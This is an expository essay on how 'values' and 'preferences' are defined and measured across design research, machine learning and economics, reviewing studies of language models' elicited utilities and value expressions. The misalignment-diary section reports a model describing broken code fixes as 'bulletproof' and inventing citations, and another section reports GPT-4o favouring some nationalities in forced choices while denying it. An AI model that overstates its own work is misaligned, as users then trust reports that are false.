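Friedman and colleagues hold that people everywhere share certain values but express them differently. Inuit families sharing an igloo, for example, have no separate rooms but protect some forms of privacy through conventions. Friedman and colleagues base this empirical claim on psychology and anthropology, and apply it only to some values. They add that values look more universal when researchers describe them abstractly. Families everywhere may care about respect for the dying but disagree about whether respect means giving the news first to the patient or to the eldest son. The claim is about which values people hold, so even if it is true, it doesn't show that those values are good.

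In *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design* (2012), Alan Borning, one of the method's three founders, and Michael Muller argued for a more modest position. They concluded that the existence of universal values makes little difference in practice, because a value takes such different forms that no single design can serve it everywhere. They also proposed that anyone who publishes a list of values should state who wrote it and why, and that papers should distinguish more clearly between what participants say and what researchers say. A statement such as "Families value openness" might be based on what relatives said, how an interviewer interpreted them, or what the design team believed before meeting them.

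Some researchers now describe their own backgrounds for this reason. In *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, a study of Korean Christians, Kwon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) say that their lead author is a Korean Catholic with limited experience of communal religious practice outside military churches. Readers can then consider whether he might have missed something about community, although the disclosure doesn't correct the analysis.

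A team that gives up universal values altogether faces a different problem, because it needs another basis for objecting when a community values discrimination. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues acknowledge difficulties with both positions. They ask who would have the moral authority to establish a universal set of values, and leave open whether value sensitive design should commit itself to an ethical theory. They also admit that most projects have not dealt directly with power. Researchers decide which stakeholders to hear, in what order, and what counts as a finding. On the ward, a consultant can attend the design meetings more easily than a dying man can, so a compromise reached there may reflect the consultant's concerns more than the patient's.

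### Values that change during the work

In *Values as Hypotheses* (2015), Nassim JafariNaimi, Lisa Nathan and Ian Hargraves object to the idea that designers first identify a value and then apply it. Following the pragmatist philosopher John Dewey, they treat a value as a hypothesis that helps people understand a situation and work out what they could do about it. People may revise the hypothesis after seeing what happens when they act on it.

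On this view, the hospital's designers would test the idea that the daughter's problem is mainly about honesty, rather than treat "honesty" as an instruction. They would design a reply based on that idea and see how conversations went. If several patients wanted company more than information, the designers might reconsider what honesty requires, or whether they had understood the problem.

Value sensitive design already allows for some of this. The cookies team revised its criteria for informed consent after evaluating its software, but it never questioned whether consent was the right value to pursue. JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves would open that choice to revision too. One difficulty with their approach is that somebody must judge whether a conversation went well, and this judgement depends on values. A pragmatist can answer that people may question those values too, as long as they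 don't try to question everything at once. That answer is reasonable for a design team with time to learn from its mistakes, but less reassuring for the first families who use the chatbot.

Participatory design, whose central commitment is democratic, reaches a similar view. It began in Scandinavian workplaces, where researchers and trade unions worked together on the computer systems that employees would have to use. In *Values-Led Participatory Design* (2012), Ole Sejer Iversen, Kim Halskov and Tuck Leong argue that participants' values emerge and develop during the collaboration, so designers can't just collect them at the start. A daughter might come to a workshop asking for comforting words, and a designer who interviewed her that day would record comfort as what she values. After rehearsing the conversation with a nurse, she might decide that having someone with her for it matters most.

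It can be hard to tell whether she discovered something she already cared about, changed her mind for good reasons, or went along with the nurse. The father may also be too ill to attend, and then the values that emerge will be other people's. Participatory designers have developed techniques for equalising power between participants, but these do little to help someone who is absent.

Value sensitive designers reply that their method can accommodate new values. Friedman and colleagues describe UrbanSim, a simulation that helps planners and residents compare possible futures for a city. Its developers committed themselves to fairness, accountability and democracy, but did not want the simulation to favour some residents' values over others', such as walkable neighbourhoods over space for businesses. They built the software in separable parts so that they could add measures as residents raised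 new concerns. Van de Poel recommends monitoring a technology after its release. He cites Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera, which people found intrusive even when it wasn't recording. Designers who had considered only the privacy of information then also had to consider the privacy of physical space.

These replies show that a team can add or redefine values late in a project, but they still assume that the team can identify values by asking or observing people. *Reconceptualizing the Notion of Values in Design Talk* questions this assumption. It examines what designers do when they answer an interviewer's questions about values, instead of treating their answers as reports of an inner preference. A designer who says "we value transparency" might be defending an earlier decision. Friedman and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They warn that people cannot reflect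 directly on many of their own concepts, so they suggest asking about hypothetical or everyday situations. They also encourage researchers to compare what people say with what they do.

### Twelve researchers and their misalignment diaries

*Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026) applies participatory methods to language models. To study how people use these models as research assistants, the researchers recruited twelve people through their own academic networks, from fields including engineering, the social sciences and the humanities. Two weeks before the workshops, they sent each participant a "misalignment diary". Participants recorded what they had asked a model to do, how the response went wrong, what they did about it, and how the exchange ended. The researchers defined misalignment broadly, as any moment when a response didn't fit what made sense, felt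 right or seemed important.

They then held four workshops of about three hours each, one in person and three online. Participants described two of their diary entries, discussed why these had mattered, and identified the values involved. The researchers provided no list of values, to avoid prompting particular answers, but they defined values as principles, commitments and qualities that mattered in the participants' work and that the participants wanted AI to respect. They excluded personal taste, such as liking blue better than brown, which Friedman, Kahn and Borning would have counted as a personal value. In the second half of each workshop, participants chose images to represent how they wanted to work with a model, and sketched tools that might help.

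Many diary entries described failures at a task, such as invented authors, incorrect quotations and garbled figures. Some described subtler problems. One participant who asked for publications on movements against slavery received mostly American material. Another wanted advice on protecting distressed participants in a study, and the model's reply suggested that the study would fail to reflect lived experience if it didn't involve people in the middle of a mental health crisis. Other complaints were about the interaction itself, as when a model described its code fixes as "bulletproof" although they didn't work. A few participants reported no misalignment.

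Participants most often mentioned values tied to research, especially scientific integrity and reliability. They also named accuracy, intellectual humility, replicability and nuance, along with broader personal commitments such as sustainability, human care and respect. Some named values for how the model should behave, such as transparency and consistency, and often treated these as means to human values such as integrity. One group discussed a trade-off between reliability and sustainability.

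Participants often struggled to connect an incident to a value. Arzberger and colleagues observe that participants rarely mentioned values explicitly, and that values became visible through breakdowns and discomfort. This fits Iversen, Halskov and Leong's view that values emerge during the work, but the workshop may also have produced some of the answers. A researcher who finds an invented citation may simply want a real one, and may mention integrity only because the exercise requires a value. We cannot tell from the study whether this happened, because every participant did the same exercise.

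Twelve people are enough to show that a kind of problem exists and to suggest options that a developer had not considered. For example, some participants thought the right response to misalignment was not to use the model, which might never occur to a developer working on better settings. But the study can't show how common these experiences or values are, even among researchers. The authors conclude that participants experienced misalignment less as abstract ethical violations than as unexpected responses and breakdowns. This describes only these twelve people, whose instructions invited them to record everyday errors. Nobody built and tested the tools that participants sketched, so there is no evidence yet that such tools would help. The authors call the study exploratory and accept that its small size and single use case limit how far its findings apply.

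Kwon and colleagues defend small studies by arguing that design research explores what could exist rather than what most people experience. They showed 21 Korean Christians four imagined AI systems for assisting prayer. One participant thought typing out prayers would encourage reflection, while another found the idea tedious. The researchers argue that even if most people shared one of these responses, the other would still be valid. This is a good reason to report both responses, but it doesn't support conclusions about how many people would share them.

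The hospital could learn from a dozen family diaries in the same way. If one daughter wrote that she closed the chatbot because it answered such a question within a second, the team would have reason to look at how fast it replies. To find out how many families felt the same way, the team would need a larger sample, chosen to represent the families who use the ward.

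## Values in machine learning: expected reward, survey scales and model behaviour

Machine-learning researchers measure several different things under the name "values." Some calculate the reward a system is expected to collect. Others give people and models the same questionnaires, or look for patterns in a model's output.

### The value function

In reinforcement learning, a system passes through a series of situations, called states, and receives a numerical reward at each step. The value of a state is the total reward that the system can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

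V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here *s* is the current state, and π is the system's policy, its rule for choosing actions. The system receives reward r₀ now, r₁ one step later, and so on. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards more the further in the future they are. E is the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes.

Suppose the only reward ahead is 10, two steps away, and the discount factor is 0.9 per step. The value of the current state is 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or 8.1. One step later, it is 9. If the system has an even chance of reaching the reward, the value at the start falls to 4.05.

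The figure of 8.1 measures how much reward to expect, and its calculation doesn't depend on whether that reward is worth pursuing. A hospital might train its chatbot with a reward of 10 whenever a relative reports that a difficult conversation with the patient went well. It might instead give 10 whenever the relative reopens the app within an hour. Two steps before either event, the value is 8.1, even if the relative comes back only because the first reply frightened her.

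A value function resembles instrumental value because a state gets its value from the reward it leads to. But that reward is a number that an engineer chose or a reward model supplied, so it need not be good in itself.

### Schwartz's circle and the World Values Survey

Other machine-learning papers use "values" for what people care about, and measure it with tools from psychology and sociology. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory is one of the most common sources. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) explains that values in this tradition are fairly abstract goals that apply across situations and orient people's preferences. Someone who values security, for example, looks for it in a job, a home and a government. People rank the importance of these goals differently.

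In his original theory, Schwartz arranged ten values in a circle according to the motives behind them. Neighbouring values are compatible, such as benevolence (concern for the people close to oneself) and universalism (concern for everyone). Values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and concern for others is opposite the pursuit of one's own success and power. The circle describes a pattern across many respondents, in which people who give benevolence a high priority tend to give power a low one.

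Since 1981, World Values Survey researchers have compared countries by asking national samples questions such as how important religion, family and work are in their lives. Analysts often summarise the results on two dimensions, traditional versus secular values and survival versus self-expression. The stated answers serve as evidence of held values, not of normative value.

Researchers who use Schwartz's values to label text leave out part of his theory. Suppose an annotator tags the hospital chatbot's two replies with whichever of the ten values they express. Schwartz classes honesty under benevolence, along with being helpful and forgiving, so the warm reply A and the candid reply B could both be tagged "benevolence", although the daughter's difficulty is that warmth and candour seem to conflict. The tags also do not rank the values by importance, and Schwartz's theory uses that ranking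 to distinguish one person's values from another's.

Researchers also turn survey questions into prompts. Dönmez and Falenska reviewed language-processing papers on values, morality and culture, and found that some treat values as the profile of a population that a model should match, while others treat them as a fairly stable profile of the model itself. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, cast doubt on both uses. They gave five language models 180 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. A researcher could therefore place the same model closer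 to one country or another by listing "very important" last instead of first.

That benchmark is fairly low. Most of the variation in answers is among people within a country, and 0.114 is only about a third of a step on a four-point scale. But researchers who use such surveys to say which country a model resembles rely on these small differences.

Khan and colleagues also instructed the models to answer as people from particular countries. With a prompt taken from earlier work, the average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the distance between two countries. An optimised prompt reduced this to 1.94 times. Even then, a country's answers were closer on average to another country's than to those of a model impersonating its people.

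Prompting models to play a person may, however, help them reproduce Schwartz's circle. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Rozen and colleagues in which models showed a human-like structure of values only when the prompt described a person for them to play. This may be because the circle is a pattern across people, and the descriptions supplied something like a group of different respondents. If so, the models might have reproduced what their training text contains about how different sorts of people answer, which would not make the values their own.

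### Utilities fitted to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a model's choices are consistent with one another, rather than using questionnaires. They call preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the model prefers one or is indifferent, and transitive if a model that prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*. They write that coherent preferences "reflect a meaningful notion of value". A utility function can represent such preferences by assigning higher numbers to outcomes the model prefers, and they treat these utilities as the model's value system.

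They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a ten per cent fall in global poverty, and tested 23 models, including GPT-4o. Each prompt described two outcomes and told the model to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers usually repeated a prompt ten times, and they swapped the order of the outcomes to cancel out any habit of picking the first. They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome's utility varies around a mean μ with variance σ²:

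P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ converts the gap between the means into a probability. If the two means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. If the means are equal, it should choose *x* half the time.

Larger models answered more decisively and produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. The largest models produced cycles in less than one per cent of sets of three outcomes, compared with a quarter if every choice were made by coin toss. The fitted utilities also predicted the remaining choices more accurately for larger models, and the researchers could estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60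 per cent of the time.

One of their tests compared models' utilities with a value function. Each of 20 short scenarios had two starting states with different probabilities of a good rather than a bad ending, such as 70 and 20 per cent. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, the starting states should have values of 0.7 and 0.2 before any discount. Larger models' utilities came closer to this pattern, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the models value some outcomes as means to others. The fit was much worse when the probabilities were unrealistic, such as when hard work made a promotion less likely.

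The best-known results are the "exchange rates". For each good, such as lives saved in a given country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b, where N is the quantity, and calculated how much of one good has the same utility as a given amount of another. For GPT-4o, roughly ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. The logarithm helps explain why the ratio can be so large. If two countries' curves have the same slope *a*, the exchange rate between them is *e* raised to the power of the difference in *b* divided by *a*. A difference of 2.3 gives a rate of about ten to one if the slope is 1, but half that difference is enough if the slope is 0.5. A large ratio can therefore mean that the model's choices depend strongly on nationality, or that they depend only weakly on the number of lives.

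The researchers also tried to replace a small model's utilities with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, another language model played six American citizens, with profiles drawn from census data. After training, the small model's answers matched the assembly's majority on 90.6 per cent of test questions, up from 73.2 per cent. The "values" it acquired were thus the other model's estimates of people's stated preferences.

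### Value words in real conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Anthropic researchers Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied what the company's Claude models wrote to ordinary users. They define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a model's response to a subjective question. They infer values from patterns in the responses and make no claim about the model's internal workings. Their definition is much broader than Mazeika and colleagues'. Under it, a reply that suggests ways to reshape an unsatisfying job can express "personal agency", whether or not the model would rank personal agency above anything else.

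"Values in the Wild" analyses conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025. Of 700,000 conversations, it kept the 308,210 in which the response required interpretation rather than mainly facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read these conversations and gave a short name to each value the AI expressed, which produced a list of 3,307 values. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4 per cent of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9 per cent and transparency in 17.4 per cent. Three-quarters of the values each appeared in fewer than 0.04 per cent. Many values depended on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" was disproportionately common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events.

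The researchers found no human values in 54.9 per cent of conversations and no AI values in 1.4 per cent, but this gap is largely a result of their method. They counted even values that Claude's responses only implied, whereas to protect privacy they counted users' values only when users stated them explicitly.

Users may not hold a value even when they state it explicitly. Authenticity was the most common human value, and it came up most often in writing marketing copy, fiction, and job applications or similar career material. A user who asks for an authentic-sounding advertisement is describing how the advertisement should sound, and may not care much about authenticity in life.

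The same caution applies to the values found in Claude's responses. A clear and thorough reply can receive the labels "clarity" and "thoroughness" for qualities that any good answer has. Human reviewers judged that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8 per cent of the time. This supports the labels as descriptions of the text, but it is weaker evidence that those values influenced the response, which a reader can't observe directly. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that conversations alone cannot fully determine underlying values, and that a Claude model might be predisposed to find helpfulness in another Claude model's work.

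They also note that transparency, helpfulness and thoroughness vary least from task to task, and compare this with Schwartz's requirement that values apply across situations. They call this only a potential parallel, and doubt that a model's score for "valuing hedonism" on Schwartz's scale means much. The model was also acting as an assistant in every conversation. A nurse who is professional with every patient may be following the rules of her job, so a researcher who wanted to know whether she valued professionalism would also look at how she behaves off duty.

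### When a model can answer "no preference"

Khan and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities depended on the forced choice, so they repeated the comparisons for 11 countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair. They conclude that such outputs are largely responses constructed to fit the question rather than signs of stable preferences in the model. They averaged ratings and didn't calculate exchange rates, so their experiment challenges the ranking but doesn't directly retest the ten-to-one figure.

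Mazeika and colleagues had already considered indifference. They noticed that models sometimes answer "A" both before and after the two outcomes swap places, and they argue that models do this to convey indifference when forced to choose. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which improved the fit of the utilities. A forced choice can therefore register indifference, and GPT-4o's choices still favoured some nationalities. Mazeika and colleagues also note that the same model may deny preferring any nationality if asked outright. On their view, "No preference" could be another such denial.

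This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the forced choices are the better evidence. Both kinds of answer are stated preferences. People who have to name a number between one and ten choose seven unusually often, and a statistician could fit a utility function to their answers, but most of them would say they have no favourite. The forced choices might reveal a bias that the model was trained to deny, or a tendency that affects the answer only when nothing else does. To find out which, researchers would need to observe the model making decisions where nationality could matter but nobody has asked about it.

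Mazeika and colleagues tested whether changing the prompt affected their results. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded them, relabelled the options and placed them within long software logs. GPT-4o's utilities remained highly correlated across these changes. But every version was still a forced choice between two outcomes, so this stability is compatible with the result Khan and colleagues found when they added a neutral answer.

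Khan and colleagues also asked models to judge job applicants' cover letters that expressed contrasting cultural values. Requiring a reason before the rating had a large effect (0.77) for letters that contrasted long-term and short-term outlooks, but almost none (0.015) for letters that contrasted attitudes to hierarchy. Some of the models' apparent preferences were therefore much more stable than others. Khan and colleagues say their work doesn't show that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid.

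Some later papers interpret the Mazeika results less carefully. *Institutional AI* (2026) infers from them that models suddenly develop structures capable of goal-directed reasoning once they reach a critical size. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) says it is debated whether AI systems have values, but also says that Mazeika and colleagues demonstrated coherent preference systems.

### Better options and better work

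Two studies from June 2026 tested whether the fitted preferences extend beyond the original choices. Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from the Mazeika study and had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, which made a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. After checks, they kept 100 ladders. They had the tested model choose between every step and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair, and counted how often it chose the step. If the model's preferences are coherent, this win rate should never fall as the outcome improves.

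On average, only 59.5 per cent of the curves passed, ranging from 10.1 per cent for a model that had not been trained as an assistant to 80.1 per cent for Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. Yet when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the higher step, which was the better version, 97.3 per cent of the time. A model could thus choose A over B, the improved A over A, and B over the improved A. Mazeika and colleagues had found such cycles to be rare.

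The test is strict, because a single small dip fails a whole curve. Most curves rose overall and were closely fitted by a steadily rising line. Ajavi and colleagues accept that the models respond to improvements, but conclude that the responses are too unreliable for the models to have the coherent values that others attribute to them. Their results also don't support the claim that coherence grows with scale. The table shows the share of curves that passed for three sizes of GPT-5.4, from smallest to largest.

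| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three, but it lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. The comparison of sizes doesn't isolate the effect of size either, since developers often train small models on the output of larger ones.

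Reversals were most common when the outcomes concerned religion or personal freedom. Ajavi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in their training text. Hard choices might also contribute. As in the small-improvement argument, a person facing a hard choice may reasonably choose A over B on one occasion and B over an improved A on another. That person would look incoherent on the test without having made a mistake.

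Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

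Entries written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. A plain instruction about the importance of doing well raised quality in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, so the models could have written better. The prize did have an effect when the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful. Those entries won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries whose prompts mentioned no prize.

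This last result complicates the conclusion that elicited preferences don't motivate models. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid, rather than selecting them from the models' own rankings. The models' work therefore responded to some consequences, but not to the differences that the forced choices had measured. The mismatch between preferences and behaviour may also be specific to quality of work. Zhou and Ackerman cite another 2026 study, by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

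### Whether coherent choices amount to valuing

Someone who puts pairs of surnames in alphabetical order makes choices that are complete and contain no cycles. A utility function would fit those choices perfectly, but she wouldn't value Abbott above Young. Making coherent choices is therefore not enough to count as valuing something. Ajavi and colleagues similarly observe that philosophers often consider such utility representations easy to obtain.

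Besides a preference ordering, Mazeika and colleagues have other evidence, including results on open questions and on the models' internal activity. This evidence makes it less likely that the utilities just summarise answers to one kind of prompt. But forced choices are relevant to at most the last of Scheffler's four conditions for valuing, which is treating facts about a thing as reasons for action. Zhou and Ackerman tested that condition more directly, and the models failed. Their result isn't conclusive, because a person can value a cause without writing a better translation for its sake.

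Valuing something doesn't require coherence either. The daughter may care deeply about both honesty and compassion and still lean towards reply A in the morning and reply B at night. The reversals that Ajavi and colleagues found weaken one argument for attributing values to models, but they don't show that models have none.

A hospital that only wants to predict what its chatbot will write does not need to answer this question. It would still have to test the model on conversations like the daughter's, because utilities that predicted nearly all of a model's forced choices did not predict how well it would write.

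## Preferences in philosophy, economics and design research

The studies that fit utilities to a language model's forced choices use a method from economics, where preferences help explain what people buy, how they vote and which jobs they take. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about what a preference is. Psychologists and design researchers also question whether people have many of their preferences before somebody asks about them.

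A preference ranks one thing against another from a particular person's point of view. It differs from a desire, because the daughter in the hospital case can want her father to feel calm and want him to know the truth without ranking either above the other. It also differs from a judgement of value, because "the daughter prefers reply B" can be true even if B is the worse reply.

The meaning of a preference also depends on exactly what someone is comparing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who prefers having a dog to having a cat might mean that she would rather have a dog and no cat than a cat and no dog. If she already owns a cat, she might mean that she would like a dog as well. "I prefer honesty to comfort" is similarly ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether the speaker would give up all comfort for honesty.

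### Four things "prefer" can mean

Hausman distinguishes four concepts of preference. If the hospital shows the daughter the warm reply A and the candid reply B, her ranking could depend on which concept the hospital has in mind.

| Concept | What it means to prefer one reply | The daughter's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| **Enjoyment comparison** | She enjoys it more | A first, because reading it calms her |
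| **Total comparative evaluation** | She judges it better, counting everything she thinks relevant | B first, because her father asked a direct question |
| **Favouring** | She gives it a better chance | A first, because she promised her brother to start with any reply that leaves the news to the doctor |
| **Choice ranking** | She picks it when she knows she has the choice | A first, if she is exhausted and can't face B |

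Comparative evaluations can also be partial, ranking options by only one criterion. In Hausman's example, Margaret Thatcher might object to government health care on ideological grounds but favour strengthening the National Health Service on political grounds. She would have to settle that conflict to reach a total ranking. The daughter faces the same problem if A is better for comfort and B is better for candour.

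Hausman argues that economists mostly use "preference" to mean a total comparative evaluation, and that they should. He holds that a person's total ranking determines what they choose unless they blunder in carrying out the choice. On this view, the exhausted daughter either blundered or ranked A higher at that moment, and neither description is obviously right. Like Frankfurt's addict, she chose against her considered judgement, and some philosophers would call her choice weakness of will.

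### From a ranking to numbers

Economists usually assume that preferences are complete and transitive, the two conditions that Mazeika and colleagues required of coherent preferences. If someone's preferences over a finite set of options meet both conditions, a utility function *u* can represent them, so that *u*(X) is greater than *u*(Y) exactly when the person prefers X to Y. Completeness gives every option a place in the order and transitivity keeps the order from looping, so an economist can number the options from worst to best, giving tied options the same number. Infinite sets need a further condition. Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no utility function represents someone who ranks options by one continuous quality and uses another only to break ties.

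Such a function is ordinal, which means that its numbers represent only order. Suppose the daughter also sees reply C, which suggests asking her father how much he wants to know. She ranks C above B and B above A. All three scales below represent her ranking equally well.

| | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reply C** | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| **Reply B** | 2 | 2 | 99 |
| **Reply A** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

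B looks almost as bad as A on Scale 2 and almost as good as C on Scale 3, but her ranking supports neither impression. Averages are equally meaningless, because the average of A and C equals B on Scale 1, is far above B on Scale 2 and is far below B on Scale 3.

Expected-utility theory gives the gaps between the numbers a meaning by asking about gambles. Suppose the daughter can have reply B for certain, or let the system send C with probability *p* and A otherwise. An analyst raises *p* until she is indifferent, and then sets

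*u*(B) = *p* × *u*(C) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(A)

If she is indifferent when *p* is 0.8, and the analyst gives C the number 1 and A the number 0, then B gets 0.8. The step from A to B is four times as large as the step from B to C, and this ratio stays the same whatever numbers the analyst chooses for A and C, as long as C's is higher. Temperature in Celsius works the same way, since its zero point and unit are conventions but differences between temperatures can be compared.

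Frank Ramsey pioneered this method in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined it in 1944. The method needs stronger assumptions than an ordinal scale does. One, independence, requires that if she likes B at least as much as A, she also likes any gamble that includes B at least as much as the same gamble with A in its place. The resulting numbers don't measure pleasure. If she hates the idea of gambling with her father's last weeks, that dislike raises the *p* she demands, so the 0.8 partly reflects it. The Bradley-Terry model, which machine-learning engineers use, instead infers the gaps between options from how often people choose one over another.

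### Whether rational people must have such rankings

Completeness is a strong demand, as hard choices like that of Sartre's student suggest, and people can often decide without it. Someone who prefers one of five options to all the rest doesn't need to rank the other four.

The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for each swap she favours. She enters a shop with stamp A and pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She has her original stamp back and is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can start again. The argument relies on her continuing to pay regardless of her earlier trades. A collector who noticed the pattern could refuse the next trade without changing how she ranks the stamps.

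Some cycles also seem understandable. In another of the entry's examples, a shopper compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each containing a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. In each comparison, she finds the two boxes equally attractive in the other two colors. An ordinary person can end up with a cycle this way, although a defender of transitivity can answer that the shopper has overlooked small differences that a perfectly rational one would notice.

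### What choices reveal

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to explain consumers' behaviour from their choices alone, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". Revealed preference theory grew out of this proposal. In the theory's simplest form, someone who chooses X when Y was also available reveals that X is at least as good as Y for her. The theory requires her choices to be consistent, so she must not choose X over Y on one occasion and Y over X on another.

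The theory has a behaviourist and a mentalist reading. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) defines behaviourism as the view that preferences and beliefs in social science only redescribe people's dispositions to behave. Mentalists hold that these terms capture real phenomena. Many economists take the moderate position that preferences differ from choices but choices are the evidence for them.

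Choices made out of politeness can violate the consistency requirement. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a dinner guest named Erna leaves the last apple in the bowl, but would have taken it if the bowl had also held an orange. She thus chooses nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second. An economist can restore consistency by treating "the last piece of fruit" and "an apple with fruit to spare" as different options, but that requires knowing how Erna sees the situation, which an observer can't tell from her hand movements alone.

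The main objection also concerns what people believe. In *Should Irrational Preferences Count*, the economist David Friedman (2006) imagines watching someone put cyanide in B's wine while B looks the other way. B then says he wants to drink what is in the glass. His stated preference matches the choice he is about to make, but neither shows that he prefers cyanide to going without, because he wants wine and falsely believes that the glass contains only wine.

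The same choice can also come from opposite preferences. In *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* (2019), Francesco Guala describes two men who both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but believes it is closed. To tell their preferences apart, an economist must know what each man believes, but inferring beliefs from behaviour requires knowing preferences. For example, someone drinking a glass of wine is evidence that he thinks it safe only if he doesn't want to die. Guala concludes that the behaviourist's reasoning is circular.

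Hausman draws a similar conclusion in "Revealed-Preference Theory", a later chapter of his 2012 book. He criticises Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who wrote that in the standard approach "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous. He thinks economists who talk this way do sound work but misdescribe it, because in practice they treat preferences as states of mind that lead to choices only together with beliefs. People also have preferences between outcomes that they can't choose between. A voter chooses how to mark her ballot, but the preference that explains her vote is about who wins, which she can't choose.

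### Sen on sympathy and commitment

Even someone with full information may choose what she likes less. In *Rational Fools*, Amartya Sen (1977) criticised the assumption that people always pursue their own interest. He distinguished two ways concern for others affects choices. If hearing about torture makes someone feel sick, her concern is sympathy, and stopping the torture would make her better off. If hearing about it doesn't make her feel worse, but she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to act against it, her concern is commitment.

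Sympathy fits easily into a theory of self-interest, because the other person's suffering is also bad for the person who sympathises. Commitment, in Sen's phrase, "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". Suppose the daughter promised her father never to lie to him about his health, so she uses reply B, and the conversation leaves her miserable for weeks. Her choice doesn't show that B was better for her, or even that she thought it was.

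Sen complained that economists use a single ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual choices. He wrote that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". According to the abstract of *Rational Fools*, commitment requires a richer structure than one ranking, including "metarankings", which rank the rankings. The daughter could have one ranking that reflects her peace of mind and another that reflects her promise, and prefer to be someone who acts on the promise.

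Hausman accepts that commitments influence choices but disagrees about how economists should use the word "preference". In *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism*, another chapter of his book, he argues that a ranking that determines choices must include every factor that people take to influence those choices. The daughter's preference for B therefore already takes the promise into account, and no other consideration remains to compete with that preference. On this view, someone can also prefer an outcome that doesn't benefit her, such as one party's victory in an election that won't affect her interests.

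Hausman's definition keeps the theory of choice simple and avoids the mistake of treating every choice as self-interested. But as Sen pointed out, the more a preference includes, the less it can show about how well a person's life is going. The Stanford Encyclopedia also expresses doubt that preferences can be linked strongly to both welfare and choice. An economist who adopts Hausman's definition therefore needs a separate argument before treating preference satisfaction as a measure of welfare.

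### Hausman and his critics

In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), Erik Angner denies both that economists use Hausman's concept of preference and that they need an explicit definition. He reads Hausman as committing economists to an implausible psychology in which people form each preference by weighing many partial evaluations. Angner argues that cognitive science has largely refuted this account, and that the economists who built the post-war theory refused to explain where preferences come from.

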